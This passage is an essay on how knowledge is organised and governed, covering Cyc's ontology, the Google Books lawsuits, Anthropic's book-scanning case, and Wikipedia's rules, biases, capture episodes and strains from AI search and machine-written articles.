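Anyone who builds an ontology has to decide what kinds of things there are before knowing everything people will want to say about them. Suppose a programmer records "John gave Mary a book" as gives(John, Mary, book). The form has no place for the date, and adding one means changing every earlier entry of that type. Cyc's staff avoided this by treating the giving itself as a thing, to which they could attach a giver, a receiver, a date and anything else. But they had to think of that first, and around 1990 they rewrote much of the system. Otlet had kept Dewey's numbers fixed to avoid the same kind of rework.

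Lenat came to think that the choice of categories mattered less than philosophers feared. A Japanese project similar to Cyc divided everything into things with and without souls, and put large trees in one group and small trees in the other. Its builders had to write twice that trees need water, which was wasteful but did no other harm. Lenat may be right about one team using one scheme, but the choice matters more when separate organisations have to combine their data, as the Semantic Web required.

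Language models avoid the problem because nobody chooses the categories. A model converts each word into a long list of numbers and adjusts them based on the words before it, so "pen" gets different numbers after "the sheep are in the" than after "the ink is in the". These values come from training, so no one has to decide in advance how many kinds of pen exist or which microtheory a sentence belongs to. Training also picks up the half-true, unstated knowledge that Cycorp spent 80 minutes per rule encoding.

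Users lose, first, reasoning they can inspect. In Cyc, the steps are the calculation that produces the answer. Many models now write out their steps before answering, and a reader can check whether those steps make sense, but they are more generated text and may not be what produced the answer.

Users also lose a stable place to correct an error, because a language model has no entry for an editor to change. Even a single date is spread across many parameters that also serve other purposes. From about 2022 researchers found ways to alter single facts inside a model, but the change often failed to carry over to related questions. A developer can retrain the model or give it a corrected document, and a user can correct it within a conversation, but none of these fixes the error at its source for everyone.

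Lenat and Marcus hoped to combine the two approaches, and some current proposals for AI-built networks of claims have a similar aim. In a trial, GPT-3, an early language model, translated into CycL an English question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day. Its version mistakenly had the date touching the object. The Cyc team thought that even a garbled draft might save time, and today's models write formal languages much better. The team also suggested testing each draft against Cyc's existing entries. This would catch a statement that contradicted an entry but miss a new falsehood that didn't, so a person would still have to check statements against their sources.

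## Google Books: millions of books scanned, few open to readers

Wells had expected microfilm to let people read any document at home, and Google came closer to that than anyone before it. In December 2004 the company announced that it would scan books from the New York Public Library and the university libraries of Harvard, Stanford, Michigan and Oxford, and let anyone search them online. It has since scanned tens of millions of volumes, with labour and money that Otlet never had, but readers can open only a minority of them because most of the others are still in copyright.

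### Five thousand books a day

Larry Page, one of Google's founders, had proposed the idea to the University of Michigan. According to *Torching the Modern-Day Library of Alexandria* (Somers, 2017), the library expected to need a thousand years to digitise its seven million volumes, and Page offered to do it in six. Google designed its own scanning stations. An operator laid each book in a motorised cradle, turned the pages by hand and fired the cameras with a foot pedal, while a laser measured the curve of the paper so that software could correct for it. A station could photograph 1,000 pages an hour.

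Google had scanned more than 12 million books by March 2011, according to Judge Denny Chin's ruling in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* (2011), or about 5,000 a day since it announced the project. The total later reached about 25 million. Somers estimates that this cost $400 million, or $16 a book, while people involved in the original agreements had guessed $10. In 2019 Google claimed more than 40 million scanned books, which is under a quarter of the 174 million distinct books in the world, by an estimate that Chin cites.

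Software turned the photographs into text and indexed every word, so the project hardly needed to classify the books. A search for "boomerang" could find books that no librarian would have filed under that subject. But the catalogue data was poor. In 2009 the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg found an edition of *Moby-Dick* listed under computers and a biography of Mae West under religion. Such mistakes did less harm than they would have in Otlet's card drawers, because readers could still find a book by searching for its words.

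### The lawsuits and the proposed settlement

Google let readers see the full text of books whose copyright had expired. For most of the others it showed "snippets", a few lines around the search term. It had not asked the copyright owners for permission, though it let them withdraw their books. In the autumn of 2005 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued Google, and five large publishers then did the same.

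Google's main defence was fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Google argued that a search index serves a different purpose from reading.

No court ruled on that argument for eight years, because in October 2008 the parties proposed a settlement that went far beyond it. They revised the settlement in November 2009 after hundreds of objections. Google would pay at least $60 for each book it had already scanned without permission. It would also provide $34.5 million, mostly to set up a Book Rights Registry that would look for copyright owners and pay them. Authors and publishers would have equal representation in the Registry.

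In return, Google could sell access to single books and subscriptions to the whole database, and place advertisements beside the pages. It would keep 10 per cent of the revenue for its costs and pass on 70 per cent of the rest, so owners would receive 63 per cent of the total. Any public library that wanted a terminal would get one, and Somers writes that anyone could have read the out-of-print books there for free.

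The settlement would have let Google display a book still on sale only if the copyright owner agreed, but an out-of-print book unless the owner objected. Most books in a research library are out of print but still in copyright, and many are "orphans", whose owners nobody can find. Because those owners could not object, their books would have opened to readers by default.

### What the objectors said

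Chin received about 500 submissions, the vast majority of them hostile, and some 6,800 copyright owners opted out.

The US Department of Justice, Amazon and Microsoft warned that the settlement would give Google a monopoly over unclaimed books. Google's rights were formally non-exclusive, but competitors could license a book only if they could find its owner. If they scanned an orphan book, whose owner could not be found, they would risk damages, while the settlement would protect Google from the missing owner's claims. Only Google could then sell a complete subscription, and it could deny rival search engines the use of the orphan books. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, told the court that Google would be able to digitise books "with impunity" for about 150 years.

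Others objected to a company controlling a public good, an objection that applies equally to an encyclopedia owned by a company. The law professor Pamela Samuelson, writing on behalf of academic authors, said that the scheme "is not a library" but a large commercial enterprise. Many academics write mainly to be read, and would have preferred free access to orphan books. Robert Darnton, the historian of the *Encyclopédie* who by then directed Harvard's library, feared that a seller without competitors would raise its subscription prices, as the publishers of scientific journals had. Chin thought that Congress, rather than "private, self-interested parties", should choose the guardian of orphan books.

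Authors objected that nobody had asked their permission. One from Texas described her grandfather's memoir, *Dust and Snow*, which he self-published in 1988. He had since died, and Google would probably have treated the book as an orphan work, although the family knew that his three daughters owned the rights. A British author wrote, "I do not want my books to be digitized." Chin agreed that copyright law does not require owners to act to keep their rights, as the settlement would have.

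Privacy groups pointed out that Google could record which books people read, how long they spent on each, and which pages they looked at. Chin called these concerns real but thought extra safeguards could address them.

On 22 March 2011 Judge Chin rejected the settlement. According to Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011), a commentary by the law professor James Grimmelmann, the legal analysis fills perhaps five of the opinion's 48 pages. Authors had sued Google over scanning and snippets. A settlement could release Google from those claims, but this one would also have licensed it to sell whole books in future, which was never at issue in the lawsuit.

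Chin suggested that the settlement include only books whose owners opted in. That would have answered many of the objections, but it would also have excluded orphan works, whose owners could not be found to opt in. The parties never agreed on a revised settlement for the whole class, and the publishers settled separately with Google in 2012.

### Legal to search, illegal to open

The authors' case continued, and in November 2013 Chin ruled that scanning for search and snippets was fair use. The federal appeals court in New York upheld this in October 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016. The appeals court reasoned that Google was giving people information about books and not a substitute for them. It helped that Google limited the snippets. Each was about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten.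 Researchers working for the authors tried for weeks and could not recover more than 16 per cent of any book. Google had already conceded, at the hearing on the settlement, that it would not have tried to defend selling entire books without permission. The rulings let Google keep its scans and show snippets from them, but did not open whole books to readers.

Somers regards the rejected settlement as a great loss to readers. Chin, who rejected it, listed benefits such as preserving crumbling out-of-print books and making books easier to convert to Braille and audio, and the National Federation of the Blind had urged him to approve it. American copyright has now expired on books published up to 1930, and publishers have issued most recent titles as e-books, so the loss is mainly of books from the decades between. The objectors wanted to leave the matter to Congress, which had failed to pass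 orphan-works bills in 2006 and 2008 and has passed none since. The Internet Archive tried lending one scan at a time for each paper copy that it or a partner library held. Publishers sued and won, and the Archive withdrew about half a million titles.

The loss was real, but the settlement was only one possible remedy. Anyone with a Norwegian internet address can read almost all of Norway's twentieth-century books online. The national library pays a society of authors and publishers a fee per page, under a law that also covers copyright owners who have not joined the society. Owners can withdraw their books, so this too is an opt-out scheme, but a legislature authorised it and no company gained a monopoly. Such a scheme would cost far more in a country with as many books as the United States. Wikipedia avoided the problem because its volunteers write their own text and release it under a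 free licence.

### What HathiTrust kept

Google gave the libraries copies of the scans made from their books. In 2008 a group of American universities pooled their copies in HathiTrust, a shared digital library based at the University of Michigan. It now holds about 19 million volumes. Anyone can read those that are out of copyright, roughly two-fifths of the total. For most of the others, a search gives only the page numbers where a word appears.

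The Authors Guild also sued these libraries in 2011. It lost on the main points in 2014, when the appeals court approved full-text search and full access for people who cannot read print. Michigan had also planned to open orphan books to its own students and staff. It suspended the plan after the Guild quickly found that one supposed orphan was by a living novelist with a literary agent, which supports the complaint about *Dust and Snow*. When the pandemic closed libraries in 2020, HathiTrust temporarily let readers at member libraries open digital copies of books that their own library held on paper.

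HathiTrust may be most valuable as insurance. Google closed Freebase when it had no more use for it, and it could do the same to Google Books, but the universities would still have their copies of the scans.

### Scanning books for AI

Developers of language models want books because they contain long, carefully edited prose. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) how Anthropic, the maker of Claude, acquired books. It first downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned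 the pages and threw away the paper.

Three authors sued, and in June 2025 Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately:

- Training on books was fair use. He called it "spectacularly" transformative, meaning that it put the books to a very different purpose from reading. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work, and he compared the software that prevented this with Google's limits on snippets.
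- Scanning the purchased books was fair use because one digital copy replaced one paper copy and stayed inside the company.
- Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained models on some of them.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, fifty times Google's proposed minimum. Owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works by April. The list includes only books registered with the US Copyright Office. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that this rule excluded many authors whose books Anthropic had pirated. Authors also resent sharing the money equally with publishers whose contracts are still in force. The Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site announced that the first payments, about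 70 per cent of each award, would go out in late November.

Anthropic's settlement succeeded where Google's failed partly because it attempted less. It settles claims over past copying but gives Anthropic no licence for the future, so copyright owners who stayed silent gave up much less than they would have under Google's. However, it does not give readers access to any books.

Other rulings have left the law unsettled. Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since models can flood the market with competing works. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. Law360's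 *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The deciding fact in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) was that Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw, for a very similar purpose. That reasoning may help publishers of reference works more than novelists, because people consult AI assistants for much the same reasons as reference books.

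The next large test is a group of cases against OpenAI in New York. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, still treated them as undecided in early November. Copyright Alliance (2026), a group representing copyright owners, argues that the Google Books ruling does not apply and that developers can buy licences in an existing market. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag answers that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Both are partly right, since large publishers do sell such licences, but nobody can buy one from the missing owner of an orphan book.

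### Learning from books that readers cannot open

A model trained on an out-of-print history can give people who live far from a research library more of the book's contents than a snippet does, but they will find it hard to check the model's answers. A snippet comes with a title and usually a page number, so a reader can order the book. An answer drawn from a model's training comes with neither, and searching the web will not help if the book is not online.

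Readers also cannot find out which books a model learned from, whereas Otlet's cards at least showed what his catalogue covered. According to Alsup's order, Anthropic's engineers kept changing their selection, favouring well-written books, and the company resisted putting on record which copies it had used.

Copyright law also discourages developers from making answers easier to check. Alsup's ruling on training relied heavily on the fact that no copies reached the public. A company that let its assistant show whole pages from a copyrighted book, so users could compare them with its answer, would weaken its defence.

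Companies that can afford it now buy and scan books that Google has already scanned, because the libraries are not allowed to share their copies of the scans. Developers without that money have to rely largely on what is free. In June 2025 Harvard released nearly a million books from its Google scans for anyone to use in training, all old enough to be out of copyright.

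## Wikipedia: the scheme that worked

Developers who train language models on free text rely heavily on Wikipedia, an encyclopedia that volunteers write and anyone may read, edit and copy. It opened in January 2001 and now has 68 million articles in more than 300 languages. It began as a way to supply rough drafts to Nupedia, an expert-reviewed encyclopedia that finished about two dozen articles before it closed.

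### Nupedia's seven steps

Jimmy Wales, a former options trader, part-owned a small internet company called Bomis. Early in 2000 he hired Larry Sanger, who was finishing a doctorate in philosophy, to organise a free online encyclopedia. The public could propose and write articles, but Sanger recalls in *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia* that he insisted no encyclopedia would be credible without expert oversight. An advisory board, mostly volunteers with doctorates, agreed on a seven-step review. An editor assigned the topic and found a lead reviewer, who judged the draft. Other reviewers commented in the open. A lead copy-editor corrected the text, a wider group of copy-editors went over it again, and the editor gave final approval.

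The first article to pass review, on atonality in music, appeared in the summer of 2000. Sanger recruited hard, offering T-shirts, coffee cups and cash prizes, and by January 2001 about 2,000 people were on the mailing list. But Wales later remembered 12 articles after 18 months, and Sanger's count was just over 20. *The Pursuit of the Universal Encyclopedia* records that when Nupedia's server crashed in September 2003, with 74 more articles in progress, nobody restored it.

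On 2 January 2001 a friend told Sanger over dinner about the wiki, a kind of website whose pages any visitor can edit. Wales had turned down Sanger's earlier ideas for a simpler system because they needed expensive programming, but a wiki needed almost no programming. Most of the advisory board did not want to be involved with the wiki, so it opened separately as Wikipedia on 15 January. It had about 600 articles by the end of that month, 3,900 in May and 13,000 in early October.

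Sanger blames Nupedia's failure on a procedure that few volunteers had the patience for, and then on neglect, because Wikipedia took up his time. He rejects the story that snobbish experts were responsible. He thinks a two-step review like that of an academic journal would soon have produced thousands of articles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which experts write and review, shows that such a model can last, but it covers a single subject, a university supports it, and after three decades it has roughly 1,800 entries.

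### How an article changes

A reader who spots a mistake in a Wikipedia article can usually press "edit", change the text and publish it at once. The software keeps every earlier version, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Anyone who thinks a change is wrong can revert it, restoring the previous text in a click or two. Volunteers "watch" articles they care about through a list of recent changes, and programs undo crude vandalism within seconds.

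Each article has a talk page where editors argue about its content. On the English edition, anyone who reverts the same page more than three times in a day risks a block. Several hundred administrators, who are volunteers approved by other editors, can block accounts, delete pages and restrict editing of contested articles to experienced editors. The article on Donald Trump is restricted in this way, yet *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future* (Gildersleve, 2025) reports 185 changes to it in about three weeks.

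Three rules govern what an article may contain:

- **Neutrality:** the article must present the significant views on its subject fairly, in proportion to their weight in reliable sources.
- **Verifiability:** a reader must be able to check each statement in a reliable published source.
- **No original research:** editors may not add their own findings or conclusions.

Sanger and Wales brought the neutrality rule and the ban on original research over from Nupedia. One of Wales's business partners had favoured several articles on each topic, each from a different viewpoint, much like Cyc's microtheories. Sanger and Wales rejected this, so people who disagree have to work on the same article.

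### What reliable sources say

For years, the test for including material under Wikipedia's verifiability policy was "verifiability, not truth". Volunteers who don't know one another's qualifications have no good way to settle whether a claim is true, but they can check whether a respected journal has published it. Wells never explained who would appoint the editors of his World Brain, a problem Wikipedia largely avoids by leaving authority with outside publishers and scholars.

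This has a drawback, as the American historian Timothy Messer-Kruse discovered. He had spent years studying the trial that followed the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago. The Wikipedia article stated that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bomb, but he knew from the records that 118 people had testified, many of them about that connection. When he corrected the sentence, other editors reverted him within minutes and told him to cite published histories instead of court documents. He waited until his own book came out in 2011 and cited it, but editors reverted him again because most historians still held the older view. An editor explained that if all historians but one wrote that the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia would have to report the green sky as the majority view.

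The editors were wrong about the trial, but the rule worked as intended. A volunteer can't weigh six weeks of testimony against a stranger's word, and most people who claim that every historian is mistaken lack Messer-Kruse's knowledge of the evidence. After he wrote about the episode in 2012, editors revised the article.

Critics object that an encyclopedia built this way inherits the biases of its sources. In May 2018 an editor rejected a draft article on the Canadian physicist Donna Strickland because it did not show enough published coverage of her. She won the Nobel Prize that October. The same requirement leaves larger gaps in the coverage of places with few newspapers and peoples who pass on their history by word of mouth.

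Editors also decide which sources count as reliable and keep a public list of their verdicts. In 2017 they ruled out the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, for most purposes. Conservatives complain that the list excludes far more of their outlets than of their opponents'. Sanger, now one of the fiercest critics, called in 2025 for Wikipedia to abolish such lists and allow competing articles on the same topic, an arrangement he had helped reject 25 years earlier. Defenders answer that the verdicts follow an outlet's record of errors and corrections. That is a reasonable test, but the editors who apply it are whoever happens to join the discussion.

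### Why this one grew

*Almost Wikipedia* (Hill, 2013) compares Wikipedia with seven earlier online encyclopedias that volunteers were supposed to write, using 11 interviews with the projects' founders and some 3,000 pages of archives. It concludes that Wikipedia attracted contributors because it offered a familiar product, made contributing easy and did not attach articles to individual authors. Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011), a report on Hill's talk about the work, adds that Wikipedia was the only one of the eight that did not build its own technology. Founders of the others saw their job as providing a platform, and one told Hill they had left the content to the community, "but there was no community".

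Wikipedia was the only great success among the eight cases, so any feature that only it had will seem to explain the result. Comparing it with Nupedia gives better evidence because the two projects shared a founder, an organiser, a funder and many volunteers. The main difference was how much a person had to do to get their work published. Nupedia finished very little even in 2000, when it had Sanger's full attention because Wikipedia had not yet started.

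Open editing depends on damage being easy to repair. Removing an obscenity takes less time than writing one. In 2004 researchers at IBM and MIT, led by Fernanda Viégas, studied Wikipedia's page histories and found that half of the deletions that removed most of an article were reversed within three minutes. Early wiki software gave editors less help with repairs, and *But it wouldn't be an encyclopedia; it would be a wiki* (2017) describes how the first Wikipedians kept modifying it. Plausible falsehoods are harder to catch. An article about the "Bicholim conflict", an invented seventeenth-century war in India, lasted more than five years, and reviewers had given it "good article" status.

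Other explanations account better for Wikipedia's survival than for its take-off. Bomis, not donors, paid the early bills, and the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation did not exist until 2003. By early 2002 Bomis could no longer afford Sanger's salary, yet Wikipedia kept growing without him. Sanger thought the free licence encouraged people to contribute. But GNUpedia, a rival that the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman announced the month Wikipedia launched, also promised free content and failed.

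The licence did limit what the owners could do. In February 2002, when advertising seemed likely, many volunteers on the Spanish edition copied its articles to a new site and left. Wales soon assured users that there would be no advertisements. Readers of the *Encyclopédie* could not have republished Diderot's text without Le Breton so easily.

Search engines sped up growth that had already begun. In his memoir *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia, Part II*, Sanger describes a loop in which Google listed more of Wikipedia's pages, more people arrived through them, and some of those people wrote new pages. Nupedia was open to the same search engines but had only about twenty articles. Timing also helped. The Interpedia project of 1993 had stalled partly over which internet technology to use, and by 2001 the Web had settled that question. Sanger tried again in 2007 with Citizendium,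 which required real names and gave experts a supervising role. It stayed tiny, but Wikipedia already had the readers by then, so expert oversight may not have been the cause.

### Volunteers and money

The English edition alone has more than seven million articles. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Guardian* article, puts the edition at 5.2 billion words and cites a Pew Research Center estimate that people viewed Wikipedia's pages 1.9 trillion times between 2015 and 2025.

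Few of those readers write anything. People have registered about 138 million accounts, but only around a quarter of a million people edit in a typical month across all languages, and roughly 40,000 make five or more edits to the English edition. That last group passed 50,000 in 2007 and then shrank for several years. In 2013 Aaron Halfaker and colleagues traced much of the decline to the automated tools and stricter rules that editors had introduced to fight vandalism. These also drove away well-meaning beginners, as other editors reverted more of their first edits.

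The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers and employs staff but does not pay anyone to write articles. Impala's *WIKIMEDIA FOUNDATION INC*, a profile drawn from tax records, lists revenue of $185.4 million, expenses of $178.6 million and assets of $286.8 million for the 2024 filing year. In one of its tax filings, the foundation reported spending $85.8 million on technology. Most of its income comes from millions of small donations, and no single source supplies as much as half. This makes Wikipedia harder to close than Otlet's office, which a minister could shut by taking back its rooms.

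The volunteers have more power over the Foundation than its accounts suggest. According to Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*, more than 1,000 editors signed a pledge of support for dismissed Foundation workers and their union. Many proposed to stop editing, apart from removing the worst vandalism, until the workers had their jobs back.

### Accuracy and bias

In December 2005 the journal *Nature* published the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy. It sent experts pairs of entries on scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica's publisher disputed many of the findings, but *Nature*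 refused to withdraw them. In *Can History Be Open Source?*, the historian Roy Rosenzweig checked 25 Wikipedia biographies of Americans and found factual errors in only four, most of them minor.

These were small samples of topics that attract careful editors, and they are twenty years old. They also give little evidence about balance, which a count of errors doesn't measure. Bill Adair, the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no errors in his own Wikipedia article, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events, played down larger ones and lacked any criticism of his work (Adair 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

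Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu looked for political slant in nearly 4,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles on American politics. They searched for phrases that one party's members of Congress use more than the other's, such as "civil rights" for Democrats and "border security" for Republicans. About 73 per cent of the Wikipedia articles contained such phrases, against 34 per cent in Britannica, and Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats. Much of the gap disappeared when they allowed for the greater length of Wikipedia's articles, and heavily revised articles showed less slant. The method detects only vocabulary, so it would miss slant in an article that used neither party's phrases but omitted every fact that one side thinks important.

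The gaps in coverage are easier to measure. About a fifth of the biographies on the English edition are of women. Francesca Tripodi found that between 2017 and early 2020, women were the subjects of more than a quarter of the biographies that editors proposed to delete, though well under a fifth of all biographies were of women. Part of the shortfall exists because the newspapers and historians that Wikipedia relies on wrote less about women, but Tripodi's result suggests that editors contribute too.

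### The capture of the Croatian Wikipedia

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can read one another's writing with little trouble. Each language nonetheless has its own Wikipedia, and a fourth covers Serbo-Croatian as a whole. Each edition makes most of its own rules and chooses its own administrators. As a result, people who would have argued over a shared article about twentieth-century wars could write separate ones instead.

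From about 2011 a small group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia. Its articles played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as an ally of Nazi Germany. They described Jasenovac as a collection and labour camp, though the Ustasha murdered some 80,000 to 100,000 people there, most of them Serbs, Jews and Roma. Administrators undid the changes of editors who objected and blocked those who persisted. Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and sources still applied, but the administrators responsible for enforcing them locally were breaking them.

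In 2013 a group on Facebook collected examples, and Croatian newspapers took up the story. The education minister, Željko Jovanović, told pupils and students to avoid the site. Editors of other language editions discussed intervening but did nothing, partly because they valued each edition's independence and partly because few of them could read the articles.

The group's control ended in 2020. Critics brought a new complaint to the site where editors of all languages settle shared matters, and in November voters there banned the most prominent administrator, who used the name Kubura, from every Wikimedia project. Editors then removed several of his allies from their posts. Checks showed that members of the group had used extra accounts to sway votes. An outside expert commissioned by the Foundation concluded in 2021 that the group had held effective control from 2011 to 2020, and recommended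 that the four editions elect administrators together so that no single faction could dominate the voting.

The recovery depended on a larger body of volunteers who could overrule the local ones, and it still took seven years from the first press reports. The English edition, which has far more editors, would be much harder to capture, but there is no larger community that could rescue it.

### Pressure from governments

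China has blocked every language edition of Wikipedia since 2019. Turkey blocked the site in April 2017 over articles that described state support for jihadist groups in Syria, and restored access in January 2020 after the constitutional court ruled that the ban violated freedom of expression. Myanmar's military blocked it after the 2021 coup. Russia instead fined the Foundation for articles about the invasion of Ukraine, while supporters of the government built Ruwiki, an edited copy made possible by the same free licence that protected the Spanish volunteers.

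Democratic governments have mostly put pressure on Wikipedia through courts and regulators. In October 2024 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of a page about a defamation suit that the news agency ANI had brought against the Foundation. The Foundation complied until India's Supreme Court overturned the order in May 2025. In Britain the Foundation went to court over the Online Safety Act because it feared having to verify its editors' identities. It lost in August 2025, though the judge warned that the ruling did not permit officials to impede Wikipedia's work.

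Pressure in the United States grew in 2025. In April Ed Martin, the acting federal prosecutor for Washington, wrote to the Foundation questioning its tax-exempt status and accusing it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda. In August two Republican leaders in the House of Representatives opened an investigation into alleged anti-Israel bias and asked for records that would help identify individual editors. In October Senator Ted Cruz sent a letter alleging left-wing bias. Gildersleve calls the House investigation "conspicuously bad-faith".

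Their complaints had some basis, as Wikipedia's elected Arbitration Committee had barred eight editors from the subject of Israel and Palestine in January 2025. But a state that knows who wrote an article can punish the writer, which is a greater danger than a biased paragraph. Saudi Arabia has given two Wikipedia volunteers long prison sentences. Le Breton cut Diderot's articles because he feared for his safety, and an editor who expects a government to learn their name has the same reason to avoid a subject.

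### Readers who no longer arrive

The loop that Sanger described depends on people clicking through to Wikipedia. Between 70 and 80 per cent of its traffic comes from search engines, and Google now often answers queries above the links, partly from Wikipedia's text.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the effect by comparing English Wikipedia articles with their German and French counterparts. Google made AI Overviews standard for American users in May 2024 but did not bring them to Germany or France until 2025. They matched about half a million English articles with the German articles on the same subjects, then repeated this with French. They compared monthly visits from search engines from December 2023 to April 2024 with those from May to December 2024. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 per cent relative to the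 German ones and by 4.82 per cent relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

Only about two-fifths of the English edition's readers are in the United States, so the loss among people who had the new feature was probably larger. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Google's general position is that the summaries send people to useful pages they would not otherwise have found. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a study of one month's browsing by 900 people, contains evidence against this. They clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. Some of that gap may arise because Google shows summaries mostly for simple questions, which would get fewer clicks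 anyway.

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. Its draft plan of April 2026 called the decline in readers and in referrals from Google a structural shift (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). Elisabet Carrera, who runs Wikimedia Norway, said that AI search takes away what Wikipedia's model depends on, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell* (2026).

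Bot traffic to Wikipedia has grown as human visits have fallen. AI companies use bots to copy pages in bulk, including obscure ones that the Foundation's servers have to fetch from its central data centres. In April 2025 the Foundation reported that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, and that the bandwidth it used for images and video had risen by half since January 2024. A year later its draft plan described the growth in bot traffic as unprecedented.

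The licence lets anyone reuse the text, so the Foundation can't charge for the articles. Instead, it launched Wikimedia Enterprise in 2021 to sell large customers a fast and reliable feed of the content. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity had also signed up. The business brought in about $8 million in the year to June 2025, a small fraction of what donors gave. *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (Claessens, 2026) reports that at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, the Foundation presented a strategy to keep the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots.

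### Articles that nobody wrote

Vandalism on Wikipedia takes little effort to commit and even less to undo. Machine-written text reverses that balance, because a language model can produce a tidy article with footnotes in seconds, while a volunteer may need an hour to discover that the footnotes do not support it. In 2024 three Princeton researchers, Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff, ran detection software over new English articles from that August. The software, which they had set to flag no more than 1 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT, flagged about 5 per cent of the new ones.

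Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, saw the problem among its own students. Its *Announcing the 2026–2027 Annual Plan* (2026) describes a real risk of invented or unverifiable content reaching the site. When Wiki Education's staff examined 178 articles that software had flagged as machine-written, only a few cited sources that did not exist. In more than two-thirds, the sources were real and relevant but did not contain the information attributed to them, so an editor who only checked that the links worked would have passed those articles.

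The English edition has tightened its rules on machine-written text in stages. Since August 2025 administrators have been able to delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it shows plain signs of unreviewed machine writing, such as invented references or a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user. That November, editors adopted a guideline against generating new articles with a language model. In March 2026 they extended it to a general ban on using one to write or rewrite article text, except to make light corrections to their own prose or to help with translation. The ban is hard to enforce, because detection software makes mistakes and careful users leave few traces.

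### If the volunteers leave

O'Shei (2026), in *Wikipedia relied on a web that sent readers back*, argues that AI companies are damaging a source they depend on. With fewer readers, Wikipedia gains fewer new editors, and those who remain spend their time checking for citations fabricated by AI instead of writing. The articles get worse, and so do the AI answers based on them.

The link from readers to editors is the least certain part of this argument. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia fell for years after 2007 while the site had an enormous audience, so editing has never simply tracked readership. A 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, summarised by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that popular new articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers after ChatGPT's launch than others did, but the evidence that people edited them less was weaker. Stack Overflow, where programmers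 answer one another's questions, is a bleaker precedent. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites whose users had little access to ChatGPT. Its contributors mostly came with problems that a chatbot could solve, whereas many Wikipedia editors write because they enjoy it or want to teach, and they can still do so when chatbots are available.

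If editors did leave in large numbers, AI assistants would not fail at once. They can already search newspapers, journals and official statistics directly, and a model trained on an article about the French Revolution retains what it learned. Articles that need constant attention, such as those on current politics, living people and new medicines, would suffer first. Assistants could still read the underlying reports, but each would have to decide which to trust when they conflict. At present volunteers make many of those decisions in public, and anyone can read their reasons on the talk page and challenge them.

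The damage appears sooner in small languages, because Wikipedia supplies a large share of the text models learn them from. In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that Kenneth Wehr, the administrator of the Greenlandic edition, had found that almost all of its roughly 1,500 articles were written by people who did not speak Greenlandic, many with machine translation. Models trained on such pages learn their mistakes, and people then use those models to write more pages. Wehr deleted most of the articles and asked for the edition to be closed, and the committee that oversees Wikipedia's languages agreed.

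## Grokipedia: an encyclopedia written and edited by one AI model

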